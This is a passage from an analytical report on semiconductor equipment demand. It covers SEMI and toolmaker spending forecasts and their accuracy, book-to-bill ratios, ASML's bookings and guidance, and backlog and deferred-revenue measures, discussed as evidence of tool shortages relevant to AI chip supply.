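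The dollar levels are harder to compare. Lam Research put 2025 spending at close to $110 billion, so its October estimate implies growth of about 41% in 2026. For SEMI's total to grow that fast, fourth-quarter billings for all equipment would have to reach about $65 billion, a third more than the third quarter's record. That is unlikely, since Lam Research forecast that its own revenue would rise only about 5% in the December quarter. The gap between the two sources probably reflects a difference in scope.

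The forecasts also differ on which chips will drive the growth. SEMI expected equipment sales for NAND flash to grow fastest in 2027, by 31%, ahead of DRAM at 27% and foundry and logic at 18%. On its July call, Lam Research put DRAM first, foundry and logic second and NAND third. This matters for AI forecasts because spending on NAND tools increases the supply of storage but not of accelerators or high-bandwidth memory.

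Some of the extra NAND spending may be spending that chipmakers moved up from later years. Lam Research had estimated that chipmakers would spend about $40 billion over several years to convert existing flash-memory lines to chips with more than 200 layers. In April 2026, it said most of this spending would happen before the end of 2027, sooner than it had expected, according to MarketBeat. The earlier timing raises the forecasts for 2026 and 2027 but reduces spending in later years, unless another round of upgrades follows. Lam Research's chief executive, Tim Archer, expects one as chipmakers move to 300 layers and beyond.

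Japan's equipment association, SEAJ, also raised its forecast in July. It expected fiscal 2026 sales of Japanese-made chip equipment to exceed ¥6 trillion for the first time, according to TechNews' *AI 旺 日本晶片設備銷售額料首破「6 兆」、創史高* (2026). SEAJ cited investment in advanced logic for AI servers and in DRAM, especially high-bandwidth memory. The forecast supports the general picture but adds little independent evidence, because SEAJ's members also supply data for SEMI's statistics. A weaker yen would also raise the figure, because Japanese toolmakers' foreign sales would be worth more in yen.

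### How accurate the forecasts were

The values below compare SEMI's December 2024 forecast for 2025, made just before the year began, with what chipmakers went on to spend. A full test of accuracy would do this for every edition of each forecast. Some of the values, including the 2025 outcomes for each type of chip, are calculated from growth rates.

| Sales in 2025, $ billion | Forecast, December 2024 | Outcome | Forecast error |
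|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry and logic | 60.2 | 65.6 | −8% |
| DRAM | 20.8 | 27.9 | −26% |
| NAND | 13.7 | 10.6 | +29% |
| All WFE | 107.9 | 116.9 | −8% |
| Test equipment | 8.1 | 11.7 | −30% |
| Assembly and packaging equipment | 5.7 | 6.1 | −7% |
| All equipment | 121 | 135.1 | −10% |

The forecast for total WFE spending was only 8% too low because errors for different kinds of chip partly cancelled out. The DRAM forecast fell short by about a quarter and the NAND forecast was almost a third too high, though SEMI's apparent reclassification may explain part of both errors. SEMI also expected Chinese purchases to shrink in 2025, but they stayed flat. The category forecasts, which matter most for AI, were much less reliable than the forecast for the total.

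Even forecasts made in the last weeks of a year were slightly low. SEMI's December 2024 estimate of WFE sales for that year was 3% below the eventual figure, and its December 2025 estimate for 2025 was 1% below.

SEMI's shorter-range forecasts have not always been more accurate than its longer-range ones. In June 2023, SEMI expected 300mm spending of $82 billion in 2024 and $102 billion in 2025. Later editions imply that the actual amounts were about $100 billion and $113 billion, so the 2024 forecast was 18% too low and the 2025 forecast 10% too low. The March 2024 forecast for 2025 came within about 3% of the later figure, closer than the one SEMI published in October 2025, when most of the year was over. The later figures are also SEMI estimates, based on its fab database, and may change again.

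These comparisons cover a boom, when forecasts are usually too low. In a downturn, the same forecasters could overestimate spending by as much.

### Whether revisions are more informative than levels

A large upward revision to a spending forecast is a better sign of a tool shortage than a high forecast alone. If everyone had expected $175 billion of spending for years, toolmakers would have built enough factory space and their suppliers would have made enough parts. But if everyone had expected $135 billion until a few months ago, the industry would have to make 30% more tools than it had planned for.

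Unexpected demand leads to a shortage only if it exceeds suppliers' spare capacity. In January 2026, Lam Research said it had nearly doubled its manufacturing capacity over four years. A company that has expanded this much can absorb a larger upward revision than one that expanded only in line with its forecasts.

Revisions may also help to predict later revisions. If forecasters used all available information each time, nobody could know in advance whether the next change would go up or down, because anything that pointed to an increase would already be in the current figure. A series of changes in the same direction therefore suggests that forecasters adjust too slowly. A simple model makes the idea precise. Let k be the share of the gap between the old forecast and the best available estimate that forecasters close at each update. Then:

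revision still to come = last revision × (1 − k) ÷ k

Suppose the best estimate is $40 billion above the old forecast, and k is the share of that gap that forecasters close in one revision. If k is 0.5, they raise their forecast by $20 billion and leave $20 billion for later revisions. If k is 0.8, they raise it by $32 billion and leave $8 billion. If k is 1, they close the whole gap, so the last revision doesn't help predict the next.

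SEMI's WFE forecasts fit the model of slow adjustment only in part. SEMI updated them four times between July 2024 and July 2026, and each time it raised its figure for the current year. If increases and decreases were equally likely and each update were independent of the last, four increases in a row would occur one time in sixteen. That is suggestive but far from conclusive, since each increase may reflect new good news about AI demand. SEMI did not always raise its forecast for the following year. It cut the 2025 figure from about $113 billion to $107.9 billion in December 2024 and slightly lowered the 2026 figure in July 2025, though it later raised both. The 300mm forecasts also count against a general rule, because the figures for both 2025 and 2026 went up, down and up again. However, the table includes only four editions, and adding the ones in between might reveal longer runs in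 one direction.

Lam Research provides more direct evidence that a published figure can lag behind what forecasters believe. In April, it said its $140 billion estimate had potential upside, which in effect meant it expected the figure to rise. It then raised the estimate by more than $10 billion. On the July call, Archer made clear that the new estimate no longer had an "upside bias", and the next increase was only a few billion dollars. One company's record over nine months cannot establish a pattern, but a forecaster can learn more about the next revision from such remarks than from the headline figure.

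The model also gives a rough estimate of how much SEMI's 2027 forecast could still rise. If WFE reaches $151 billion in 2026, as billings suggest, and grows by 30% in 2027, as Applied Materials expects, the 2027 total will be about $197 billion. SEMI's July revision would then have closed $40 billion, or 65%, of the $62 billion gap between its earlier forecast and that total, leaving $22 billion. Some of the remaining gap reflects news from after July, so SEMI may have adjusted faster than the 65% implies. The estimate also depends on a forecast from Applied Materials, which sells the tools.

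### Why a higher forecast can mean that supply is easing

Forecasts of wafer fab equipment spending predict what chipmakers will actually buy, so demand, suppliers' output and clean-room space limit the forecasts just as they limit recorded spending. An upward revision can therefore reflect higher demand or a looser limit on supply. In this invented example, clean-room space limits spending at the start.

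| $ billion | Original forecast | Demand rises | Clean-room space grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools wanted | 180 | 200 | 180 |
| Suppliers can ship | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Clean rooms can hold | 140 | 140 | 150 |
| Forecast spending | 140 | 140 | 150 |
| Wanted but not obtained | 40 | 60 | 30 |

When demand rises, unmet demand grows by half but the spending forecast stays the same. If chipmakers instead find more space, the forecast rises by $10 billion and unmet demand shrinks. Treating every upward revision as a sign of a worsening shortage would therefore be wrong in both cases.

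Lam Research's estimates for 2026 followed the last column, at least in part. In January, the company said that a lack of clean-room space was limiting growth in spending. By July, its estimate had still risen from $140 billion to about $150 billion. Archer said that month that chipmakers had found a little more room in their fabs and dealt with the tools that were slowing production, which allowed them to buy others. Demand also had to be strong, since extra space raises spending only if chipmakers have a use for it.

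The forecasts for 2027 also depend on clean-room space. In April, Bettinger named its growth as the main reason to expect a good year, according to TIKR's *Lam Research Stock Posts Third Straight Record Quarter as WFE Outlook Rises*. Applied Materials' finance chief, Brice Hill, still described clean rooms as a limit in November. If builders finish the new fabs late, forecasters will have to lower their figures for 2027 even though chipmakers want as many tools as before. If the fabs open on time, the limit may instead be how many tools suppliers can ship. In the example, if clean rooms had space for $170 billion of tools, the forecast would rise only to the $160 billion that suppliers can ship, and the remaining $20 billion of unmet demand would be a true tool shortage. Lam Research warned in its October outlook that shortages of some components could prevent the industry from meeting demand.

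## Bookings and the book-to-bill ratio

Suppliers' capacity to ship tools limits spending totals and forecasts but not orders, so orders are the first published figures in which unmet demand can appear. Bookings are the value of firm orders that a supplier accepts in a period, usually minus cancellations. The book-to-bill ratio is bookings divided by billings over the same period. A supplier that accepts $120 million of orders in a quarter and invoices $100 million has a ratio of 1.2.

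### Choices behind the definitions

Each supplier decides what makes an order firm. ASML books only orders with written authorisation, which excludes forecasts and verbal promises. Suppose a chipmaker signs an agreement to buy 40 etchers over two years and sends a purchase order for the first ten. A supplier that books only purchase orders would record ten, while one that also counts provisional orders would record 40 and have to reverse some if the chipmaker changed its plans.

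ASML reports "net bookings". Stocktwits' *ASML Stock Rises Premarket After Q3 Results* defines these as orders minus cancellations and other adjustments, though ASML's own definition does not mention cancellations. A net figure fits the backlog identity, but it combines new orders and cancellations into one number. Net bookings of 100 can come from 100 of new orders, or from 160 of new orders and 60 of cancellations. In the second case, some buyers are leaving the queue while others join it, but an outsider can't tell this from the net figure.

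Toolmakers' revenue includes servicing and upgrades, but their bookings may cover only new machines. Dividing those bookings by total revenue makes the book-to-bill ratio too low, and the error grows as servicing and upgrades make up more of that revenue.

Averaging also affects the ratio. SEMI publishes its North American figures only as three-month averages, a method it took from the US Department of Commerce to smooth volatile monthly data. Suppose billings and orders are both 100 a month, except for one month when a large purchase lifts orders to 190. The averaged ratio rises to 1.3, stays there for two more months and then returns to 1.0. It falls because the large order has left the average, even though demand did not change that month.

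### The SEMI and SEAJ ratios

The best-known book-to-bill ratio of the 1980s and 1990s covered chips rather than tools. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chipmakers, published it monthly. The Los Angeles Times article *Orders for Chips Decline* (1989) calls it the industry's most closely watched indicator and describes 1.0 as the borderline between improvement and decline.

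SEMI published a similar ratio for equipment. A value of 1.05 meant $105 of orders for every $100 of product billed (SEMI, 2016). The figures covered the worldwide business of equipment makers based in North America, so they included an Applied Materials etcher sold to a Taiwanese chipmaker but not an ASML scanner sold to an American one.

The ratio varied widely over the industry's cycles. It stood at 1.24 in June 1999, during a recovery, according to *Semiconductor Industry Shows Signs of Recovery* (1999). In the slump after the dot-com boom, it fell to 0.42 one April, its lowest value in at least a decade. Analysts had expected 0.60, InternetNews' *The Chips Are Down* reported.

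SEMI's last release, reproduced in Semiconductor Digest's *North American semiconductor equipment industry posts December 2016 book-to-bill ratio of 1.06* (2017), listed these values:

| Three-month average, 2016 | Bookings, $ million | Billings, $ million | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 1,795.4 | 1,707.9 | 1.05 |
| August | 1,753.4 | 1,709.0 | 1.03 |
| September | 1,567.2 | 1,493.3 | 1.05 |
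| October | 1,488.4 | 1,630.4 | 0.91 |
| November | 1,547.5 | 1,613.3 | 0.96 |
| December (preliminary) | 1,985.4 | 1,865.8 | 1.06 |

Average monthly billings had risen to $2.03 billion by March 2017, 24% above the October level, so the October and November values were not the start of a decline. SEMI (2017) said billings were at their highest since March 2001.

The last equipment book-to-bill ratio SEMI published was for December 2016. SEMI (2017) explained in February that some participating companies had changed their reporting because they no longer considered order data necessary for their analysis of the industry. SEMI depends on voluntary data, so it cannot calculate a reliable total when important members leave out their orders. From January 2017, SEMI's worldwide report with SEAJ included bookings only for back-end equipment, which tests and packages finished chips.

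SEMI still issues a monthly report on North American companies' billings about three weeks after each month ends, but it stopped issuing the accompanying press release in February 2022. A notice on SEMI's website describes the worldwide report as containing billings and bookings but doesn't mention that the bookings cover only back-end equipment, so a reader could easily conclude that SEMI still collects orders for wafer tools.

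Japan's ratio lasted longer. SEAJ calculated it the same way for toolmakers based in Japan. In April 2008 their orders averaged ¥104.7 billion a month and their billings ¥137.3 billion, a ratio of 0.76, according to the technology news site CIOL. SEMI was still directing readers to SEAJ's book-to-bill report in April 2017, but by July 2026 SEAJ's monthly release gave only billings (*Japanese Semiconductor Equipment Industry Posts June 2026 Billings of ¥513,610 million*, 2026). Outsiders who want order data for wafer tools must now collect it company by company.

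### Why the ratio tracks changes in tightness

The backlog identity shows what the ratio measures. If a supplier invoices each tool when it ships, and bookings are net of cancellations, then:

change in backlog = bookings − billings = billings × (ratio − 1)

Dividing by shipments turns this into a waiting time. As long as shipments stay constant:

change in the wait, in quarters = quarterly ratio − 1

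A ratio of 1.5 therefore adds half a quarter to the wait for a new order, whether the wait was one quarter or ten. In the earlier example, suppose orders fall to 100 a quarter, and later to 80, after the year in which they ran at 150 against shipments of 100.

| Quarter | Orders | Shipments | Book-to-bill ratio | Closing backlog | Wait for a new order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the boom | 100 | 100 | 1.0 | 200 | 2 quarters |
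| 1 | 150 | 100 | 1.5 | 250 | 2.5 quarters |
| 4 | 150 | 100 | 1.5 | 400 | 4 quarters |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 1.0 | 400 | 4 quarters |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 1.0 | 400 | 4 quarters |
| 7 | 80 | 100 | 0.8 | 380 | 3.8 quarters |
| 8 | 80 | 100 | 0.8 | 360 | 3.6 quarters |

In quarter 5 the ratio returns to its value before the boom, but a new buyer still waits twice as long as before the boom. In quarter 7 the ratio falls below 1.0, a traditional sign of industry decline, but the wait is still 3.8 quarters. A forecaster can calculate the wait by adding up each quarter's ratio minus one, but must know the starting wait and correct for any change in shipments.

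That correction can be large when suppliers are expanding. Suppose the supplier raises shipments to 150 in quarter 5 and can keep them there, while orders rise to 165. The ratio is 1.1 and the backlog grows to 415, yet the wait falls from 4 quarters to 2.8. Orders would have to reach 350, a ratio of 2.3, to keep the wait at 4 quarters. The ratio can therefore be somewhat above 1.0 while a shortage is easing quickly.

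The ratio can also fail to show a shortage at all if the supplier limits the orders it accepts. Suppose chipmakers want 150 tools a quarter for a year from each of two suppliers, and each supplier can ship only 100. One supplier accepts every order, while the other accepts only enough to fill its delivery slots and asks the remaining customers to come back later.

| After four quarters | Accepts every order | Accepts 100 a quarter |
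|---|---|---|
| Bookings per quarter | 150 | 100 |
| Book-to-bill ratio | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Backlog | 400 | 200 |
| Backlog divided by quarterly shipments | 4 quarters | 2 quarters |
| Tools wanted but not yet ordered | 0 | 200 |

Buyers are equally short of tools in both cases. At the second supplier, the excess demand does not enter bookings, so the ratio stays at 1.0 and the backlog looks normal. If that supplier later opens its schedule for another year, it may book all 200 at once. Its ratio would then jump even though demand had not changed that quarter.

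The limit on slots may hold down ASML's bookings. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that some ASML customers have asked about placing orders for 2029 and even 2030, and bookings depend partly on when ASML agrees to take such orders. Bookings may also include duplicate or early orders, which raise the ratio and overstate what chipmakers need.

### How investors and analysts used the chip ratio

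Chandra, Procassini and Waymire (1999), in *The Use of Trade Association Disclosures by Investors and Analysts*, tested whether share prices reacted to the SIA's monthly Flash Reports, which gave total new orders and shipments of chips. Earlier theoretical work suggested that companies might not give a trade association reliable data, and share prices should not react to order totals that are too unreliable to be useful.

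Chipmakers' share prices moved significantly on the days when the reports appeared. Prices moved more when the reported numbers had changed more, and the size of the reaction varied with each company's characteristics. Further tests showed that the useful information was mainly in new orders, which were linked to changes in individual companies' sales. The reports also helped to explain quarterly share prices beyond what the companies' own earnings explained. Analysts used the figures mainly to judge whether a change in a company's quarterly sales would last.

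A companion study, *Timely Industry Information as an Assurance Service* (Fargher, Gorman and Wilkins, 1998), gives a more modest estimate of the ratio's effect. It describes the sample in an earlier version of the work by Chandra and colleagues as a small group of chipmakers. Its own sample was 70 companies in semiconductors and related components, with returns measured on the day of the press release and the day after for all 36 monthly announcements from 1994 to 1996. The accounting firm Price Waterhouse collected the data for the ratio from companies that volunteered them, and the SIA released the ratio between the ninth and the twelfth of the following month.

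Eight of the 36 announcements produced a price reaction that was significant at the 10% level. Chance alone would produce about four, and eight or more only about 2% of the time if the announcements were independent. On average, prices rose significantly when the ratio increased but did not react significantly when it fell. Fargher and colleagues note that the ratio covered only American orders and sales, about 30% of world demand, and that outsiders could not verify the survey.

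Some of this should also apply to tools. Orders precede sales in both industries, so a total compiled within weeks can contain information that company accounts do not yet show. Chandra and colleagues' work also suggests that a trade association can collect usable figures from competitors. But tool orders are larger, come from fewer buyers and take longer to fill, so one month's total is noisier and relates to sales further in the future.

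In the one direct test of the equipment ratio, a master's thesis at National Taiwan University titled *The Research on the Information Content of Trade Association Disclosures*, Lu (2001) compared SEMI's figures with the share prices of Taiwanese chip companies. Share prices did not detectably react to the monthly ratio around the announcement dates, but the yearly ratio did add information beyond yearly earnings. Taiwanese chip companies buy tools rather than make them, so the monthly result does not show that investors in toolmakers ignored the ratio.

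None of these studies tested whether the ratio identified shortages, which higher orders and share prices do not by themselves imply.

### ASML's bookings in 2025

ASML's accounts show how much the book-to-bill ratio depends on whether bookings are divided by total sales or by system sales. In the table, system sales are total sales minus the servicing and upgrades that ASML reports as Installed Base Management.

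| € billion | Bookings | Total sales | System sales | Ratio on total sales | Ratio on system sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 5.40 | 7.52 | 5.55 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 13.16 | 9.72 | 7.58 | 1.35 | 1.73 |
| Full year 2024 | 18.90 | 28.26 | 21.77 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Full year 2025 | 28.04 | 32.67 | 24.47 | 0.86 | 1.15 |

ASML's book-to-bill ratio is better calculated on system sales than on total sales, because its bookings cover system orders. The full-year figures for 2025 confirm this. The ratio was 1.15 on system sales and 0.86 on total sales, and ASML's backlog grew that year, as a ratio above 1 implies.

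Fourth-quarter bookings were 2.4 times those of the third quarter and made up 47% of the year's total. They were almost twice the average analyst estimate of €6.85 billion reported in Bloomberg Law's *ASML Investors Press Executives on Outlook Despite Bookings Beat* (2026). EUV scanners accounted for €7.4 billion of the orders. Memory makers also ordered about €7.4 billion of systems of all kinds and, unusually, ordered more than makers of logic chips, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. This matters for AI because high-bandwidth memory was one source of the demand.

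The jump did not mean that demand for scanners had more than doubled in three months, because the timing of one large order can change a quarter's bookings substantially. A standard EUV scanner costs €170 million to €200 million, according to heise online, so an order for 20 is worth €3.4 billion to €4 billion. If one chipmaker signs such an order in early October instead of late September, an amount equal to about two-thirds of the third quarter's bookings moves into the fourth. heise online also notes that ASML does not disclose the delivery dates of its orders, so an outsider could not tell how many of the fourth-quarter orders were for tools wanted in 2026 and how many were placed early for later years.

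### ASML's decision to stop publishing bookings

ASML announced in January 2025, with its 2024 results, that the fourth quarter of 2025 would be the last for which it published bookings. It promised to publish its total backlog once a year instead. Finance chief Roger Dassen said in ASML's video interview that purchase orders can be lumpy and do not necessarily reflect the momentum of the business. He said the company bases its expectations on regular reviews of customers' plans and is much less influenced by bookings.

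ASML also argued that the quarterly bookings figure made its share price too volatile, according to Reuters reporter Toby Sterling. Orders take roughly six to 18 months to fill, so investors cannot easily predict sales from one quarter's total. ASML considered its guidance, the sales forecast it publishes for investors, a better indicator.

ASML's recent bookings supported the complaint about lumpiness. They had reached a record €9.2 billion in the fourth quarter of 2023, which raised investors' hopes for the following year. Van Gerven (2025) recounts in *ASML cautions against euphoria after solid quarter* that those hopes had failed by October 2024, that the share price fell sharply and that a group of investors sued. Bookings for the third quarter of 2024 were only €2.6 billion. They rose to €7.1 billion in the next quarter, probably because of when the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC placed its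 orders. Yet ASML's sales and profit margin for 2024 matched the forecast it had made that January.

Sara Russo, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, agreed that a single quarter of bookings is a poor guide to the long-term health of the business. But she told Sterling that investors would no longer be able to follow average bookings or judge how secure the backlog was for the next year or more. Michael Roeg, an analyst at the bank Degroof Petercam, at first saw the decision as a step back in transparency, but thought the capital budgets of TSMC, Intel and Samsung already gave investors enough information. Van Gerven suggested the change might also help ASML restrain investors' expectations.

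Russo's point is more important for judging a shortage. Investors could reduce lumpiness by averaging four quarters, which gives a ratio of 1.15 for 2025 instead of 1.73 for its last quarter, but the company no longer publishes the figures they would need.

Since then, ASML has described its orders only in words, calling order intake "very strong" in April (ASML, 2026) and "extremely strong" in July (ASML, 2026). In October, chief executive Christophe Fouquet said the order book's momentum had increased each quarter that year. That could mean that bookings had risen every quarter or that the backlog had grown faster each quarter, and these differ if shipments also changed.

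### How well guidance replaced bookings

ASML's guidance was accurate in the first year after the announcement. In January 2025 the company forecast sales of €30 billion to €35 billion for the year, and actual sales were €32.7 billion, near the midpoint. Its forecasts for 2026 were much less accurate.

| Date of statement | ASML's expectation for 2026 sales |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Growth no longer assured |
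| October 2025 | Not below 2025 |
| January 2026 | €34 billion to €39 billion |
| April 2026 | €36 billion to €40 billion |
| July 2026 | €43 billion to €45 billion |
| October 2026 | €44 billion to €45 billion |

In July 2025 Fouquet withdrew a forecast of growth in 2026, blaming trade disputes and global tensions, according to The Edge Singapore. Three months later ASML (2025) ruled out a fall in sales. The midpoint of the January 2026 range implied growth of 12% over 2025, and the midpoint of the October range implied 36%. The bottom of the October range was 13% above the top of January's. Outside analysts were also too pessimistic in January, when they doubted that ASML could reach the top of its range.

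The January guidance was therefore a poor predictor of 2026 sales, but bookings would have been a better one only if investors had known how to interpret them. A simple forecast adds annualized recent system orders to service sales at their 2025 level of €8.2 billion.

| Orders used, € billion | Annual rate of orders | Implied 2026 sales |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 52.6 | 60.8 |
| Second half of 2025 | 37.1 | 45.3 |
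| All of 2025 | 28.0 | 36.2 |

The last quarter alone gives a forecast that is far too high, while the full year gives one close to ASML's January guidance. Half a year gives almost the right answer, but nobody had a reason to choose that period in advance, and two errors cancel out in the result. Servicing and upgrades brought in about €8.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, already more than in all of 2025. If they stay at the third-quarter level of €3.3 billion, their total for the year will be almost €12 billion, and system sales will be about €33 billion instead of the €37 billion the calculation assumes.

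Strong service sales also explain part of the missed guidance. They would account for nearly a third of ASML's expected growth in 2026, and system bookings do not include them. Chipmakers that cannot get enough new scanners can buy upgrades that make their existing ones faster, so upgrade sales may also reflect tight supply.

The 2026 miss shows that ASML's guidance can be wrong, but not how often it is wrong or that bookings predict sales better. ASML met its forecasts for 2024 and 2025, and a fair comparison of guidance with bookings would need many years in which it published both. The miss does reveal a weakness in guidance based on customers' plans. Such guidance changes only when customers change those plans, so it can be furthest from the outcome when demand is accelerating, which is also when a shortage is most likely to develop.

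Like industry spending forecasts, sales guidance cannot exceed what the supplier expects to deliver. In October 2026, ASML raised only the lower end of its range, by €1 billion, even though its outlook for supply had become much worse, according to Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up with AI demand* (2026). It warned the same day that its planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand. ASML had already planned to raise its capacity for low-NA EUV scanners, the standard type, and for immersion scanners, an older kind, by 30% in 2027. It had also been studying a similar increase for 2028 and was now looking for ways to go beyond that.

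Outsiders can still estimate ASML's bookings for a year by adding its system sales to the change in its annual backlog. This calculation was close to accurate for 2025, but it doesn't show when during the year orders arrived, and an estimate that includes orders from early 2026 won't be available until about a year after they were placed.

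## Backlog, contract obligations and customer down payments

Backlog is the total of booked orders that a supplier has yet to deliver or record as revenue. Companies also report three related balances: remaining performance obligations, deferred revenue and customer deposits. All four tend to grow in a boom, but each can also grow for reasons unrelated to a tool shortage.

### How one order passes through the accounts

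Each company defines backlog for itself, but accounting rules define remaining performance obligations as the part of the price in existing contracts that the company has yet to earn. Deferred revenue is narrower and covers only amounts that customers have paid, or owe on an invoice, before the company has earned them. Customer deposits are cash that customers have paid in advance.

Suppose a chipmaker orders $100 million of etchers. At first, either side can cancel without compensating the other. Three months later the chipmaker makes a $20 million down payment, and from then on cancelling carries a penalty. The supplier delivers the etchers in month 15 and invoices the remaining $80 million. Two months later it finishes the installation, which accounts for $4 million of the price.

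| $ million | Backlog | Remaining performance obligations | Deferred revenue | Customer deposits | Revenue to date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier accepts the order | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chipmaker makes the down payment | 100 | 100 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Supplier delivers the etchers | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 96 |
| Supplier completes installation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Deferred revenue is a fifth of backlog for a year because the down payment is a fifth of the price. If the contract had required 40% down, deferred revenue would have been twice as large for the same etchers and delivery date.

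### What the accounting rules require

Companies that use US accounting rules report revenue under ASC 606, and those that use international rules report it under IFRS 15. The two standard-setters developed the standards together, so the requirements are nearly identical. ASML reports under both sets of rules, and the main recurring differences it lists concern development costs, equity investments and income taxes, not revenue.

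Under both US and international accounting standards, a contract must give the parties enforceable rights. An order does not qualify if either side can cancel it without compensating the other before anyone has performed any of it. Companies must disclose how much contracted revenue they have yet to earn and when they expect to earn it, but they may leave out contracts originally expected to last a year or less. US rules require listed companies to disclose this every quarter, while international rules require it only once a year.

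Neither standard requires a backlog figure. The US Securities and Exchange Commission used to ask companies for the amount of their firm backlog where it was material, but dropped backlog from its list of required topics in 2020. Companies that still publish a backlog figure can therefore decide what to include in it.

These choices can make identical order books look very different. For example, three suppliers might each hold $60 million of tool orders due within a year, $30 million of tool orders due later and $20 million of service contracts lasting several years.

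- A supplier that counts only tools reports $90 million.
- A supplier that counts tools and services reports $110 million.
- A supplier that uses the one-year exemption reports $50 million, because it leaves out the tools due within a year.

The exemption can also make contracted revenue jump even when no customer has ordered more. If new orders start to take 13 months to fill instead of 11, they no longer qualify for the exemption, so the total includes them. The jump would be a real sign of slower deliveries, but it would greatly exaggerate the slowdown.

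Suppliers can also differ in how they count cancellable orders. One with a strict view of when a contract is enforceable would leave out orders that another counts, even if both expect their customers to take every tool.

### What the toolmakers disclose

The table covers the four largest toolmakers that report under US rules. KLA's figures come from the data service OpenCapital's *Customer Deposits* and *Purchase Commitment, Remaining Minimum Amount Committed*.

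| Company | Measure | How often | Recent figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | Backlog, systems only | Yearly | €38.8 billion, December 2025 |
| ASML | Contract liabilities | At least yearly | €19.4 billion, December 2025 |
| Applied Materials | Contract liabilities | Quarterly | $3.3 billion, July 2026 |
| Lam Research | Deferred revenue | Quarterly | $2.43 billion, June 2026 |
| Lam Research | Tools shipped to Japan and awaiting acceptance | Quarterly | $0.49 billion, June 2026 |
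| KLA | Customer deposits | Quarterly | $0.41 billion, March 2026 |
| KLA | Commitments to buy from its own suppliers | Quarterly | $4.83 billion, March 2026 |

Applied Materials has given a backlog total in its annual reports, and KLA gives its remaining performance obligations in its quarterly reports. Tokyo Electron lists down payments as customer advances on its balance sheet. It reports under Japanese rules, which closely follow the international revenue standard.

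Lam Research offers the least information about unfilled orders. Its quarterly report for September 2025 listed only its deferred revenue of $2.77 billion as contracted revenue still to be earned. That was about seven weeks of revenue, far too little to be the whole order book of a company whose customers plan years ahead. The figure excludes orders that Lam had neither invoiced nor taken money for, probably because of the one-year exemption.

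Customers' advance payments also differ too much between companies to show whose tools are scarcest. ASML's contract liabilities equal about seven months of sales at its 2025 pace, Lam Research's deferred revenue about one month at its June 2026 pace, and KLA's deposits less than two weeks at its March 2026 pace. Most of the difference probably comes from contract terms, since down payments are standard at ASML but not at every toolmaker.

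Changes within one company are more useful but can still be hard to interpret. ASML's contract liabilities were about half the size of its backlog at the end of both 2024 and 2025, so they added little to what the backlog already showed. A year-end balance could also be higher than the balance in a typical month. ASML's cash and short-term investments rose from €5.1 billion to €13.3 billion in the last quarter of 2025, although its net income for the quarter was only €2.8 billion. They had also stood at €12.7 billion a year earlier, which suggests that customers make many of their payments towards the end of the year.

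### Backlog in months of sales

Dividing backlog by sales makes companies of different sizes comparable and gives a rough idea of the wait for a new order. For ASML at the end of 2025, the simplest version is:

€38.8 billion ÷ €32.7 billion × 12 = 14.3 months

ASML's backlog, like its bookings, covers only systems, so system sales are again the better divisor. With the €24.5 billion reported by ASML, the result is:

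€38.8 billion ÷ €24.5 billion × 12 = 19.0 months

The nineteen-month figure better describes the backlog relative to past output, but it overstates the wait because ASML is shipping more each year. ASML's sales guidance and its service revenue so far imply system sales of about €33 billion in 2026. Deliveries at that rate would leave €5.8 billion of the original backlog at the end of the year. If system sales then grew by 30% in 2027, in line with the increase ASML planned for its main scanner types, they would reach about €43 billion. At that rate, ASML would clear the rest in less than two months, for a total of 13.6 months.

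The crude figure of 14 months is close to the corrected one only because two errors roughly cancel out. Including services in sales makes the backlog look shorter, and ignoring growth makes it look longer.

A hypothetical supplier shipped $100 million of tools last year and has a backlog of $150 million. Dividing the backlog by last year's shipments gives 18 months, however fast shipments grow this year.

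| Yearly change in shipments | Shipments in the next two years, $ million | Time to clear the backlog |
|---|---|---|
| −20% | 80, then 64 | 25.4 months |
| 0% | 100, then 100 | 18.0 months |
| +20% | 120, then 144 | 14.5 months |
| +40% | 140, then 196 | 12.6 months |

Dividing a supplier's order book by its past year's revenue overstates the wait in a boom and understates it when output is falling, for instance because the supplier cannot get parts. KLA had revenue of $13.58 billion in the year to June 2026, or about $3.4 billion a quarter, according to Quartr's *KLA (KLAC) Q4 2026 earnings summary* (2026). It forecast $4.7 billion for the quarter to December, according to EconoTimes' *KLA Revenue Climbs 28.9% as Company Forecasts $4.7 Billion Quarter* (2026). Dividing KLA's order book by the year's revenue would therefore give a wait 38% longer than the December forecast implies.

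A company-wide figure also combines customers whose orders are growing at different speeds. Memory makers accounted for 40% of ASML's backlog, or €15.5 billion, according to heise online. They bought €8.4 billion of systems in 2025, so their backlog equalled about 22 months of deliveries at the 2025 rate, compared with about 17 months for logic. Memory makers may not have to wait five months longer, since ASML could give them a larger share of its 2026 output. They may also have asked for later delivery dates.

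Even a correctly calculated wait is weak evidence of scarcity without a normal level to compare it with. ASML ended 2024 with a backlog of €35.9 billion after system sales of €21.8 billion, which equals 19.8 months of sales at that year's rate. By this measure the backlog was slightly shorter at the end of 2025, despite record orders during the year, because sales had grown faster than the backlog. ASML did not warn until October 2026 that supply would fall short of demand, so an outsider could not have distinguished either figure from the company's usual long order book.

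### Lam Research's deferred revenue

Lam Research matters more than ASML to a forecaster interested in etch and deposition. Investors have no backlog total to follow, so they watch Lam's deferred revenue, which the company put at $2.43 billion in June 2026, up $213 million in three months. Finance chief Doug Bettinger said customer down payments were the largest of several causes of the increase (transcript from StatementDog).

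The increase reversed only part of an earlier fall. Lam Research reported that the balance had risen slightly to $2.77 billion in September 2025, then dropped to $2.25 billion in the following quarter and to $2.22 billion in March 2026 (Lam Research, 2026).

| Quarter ending | Deferred revenue, $ billion | Revenue in the quarter, $ billion | Deferred revenue as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
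| June 2025 | 2.68 | 5.17 | 52% |
| September 2025 | 2.77 | 5.32 | 52% |
| December 2025 | 2.25 | 5.34 | 42% |
| March 2026 | 2.22 | 5.84 | 38% |
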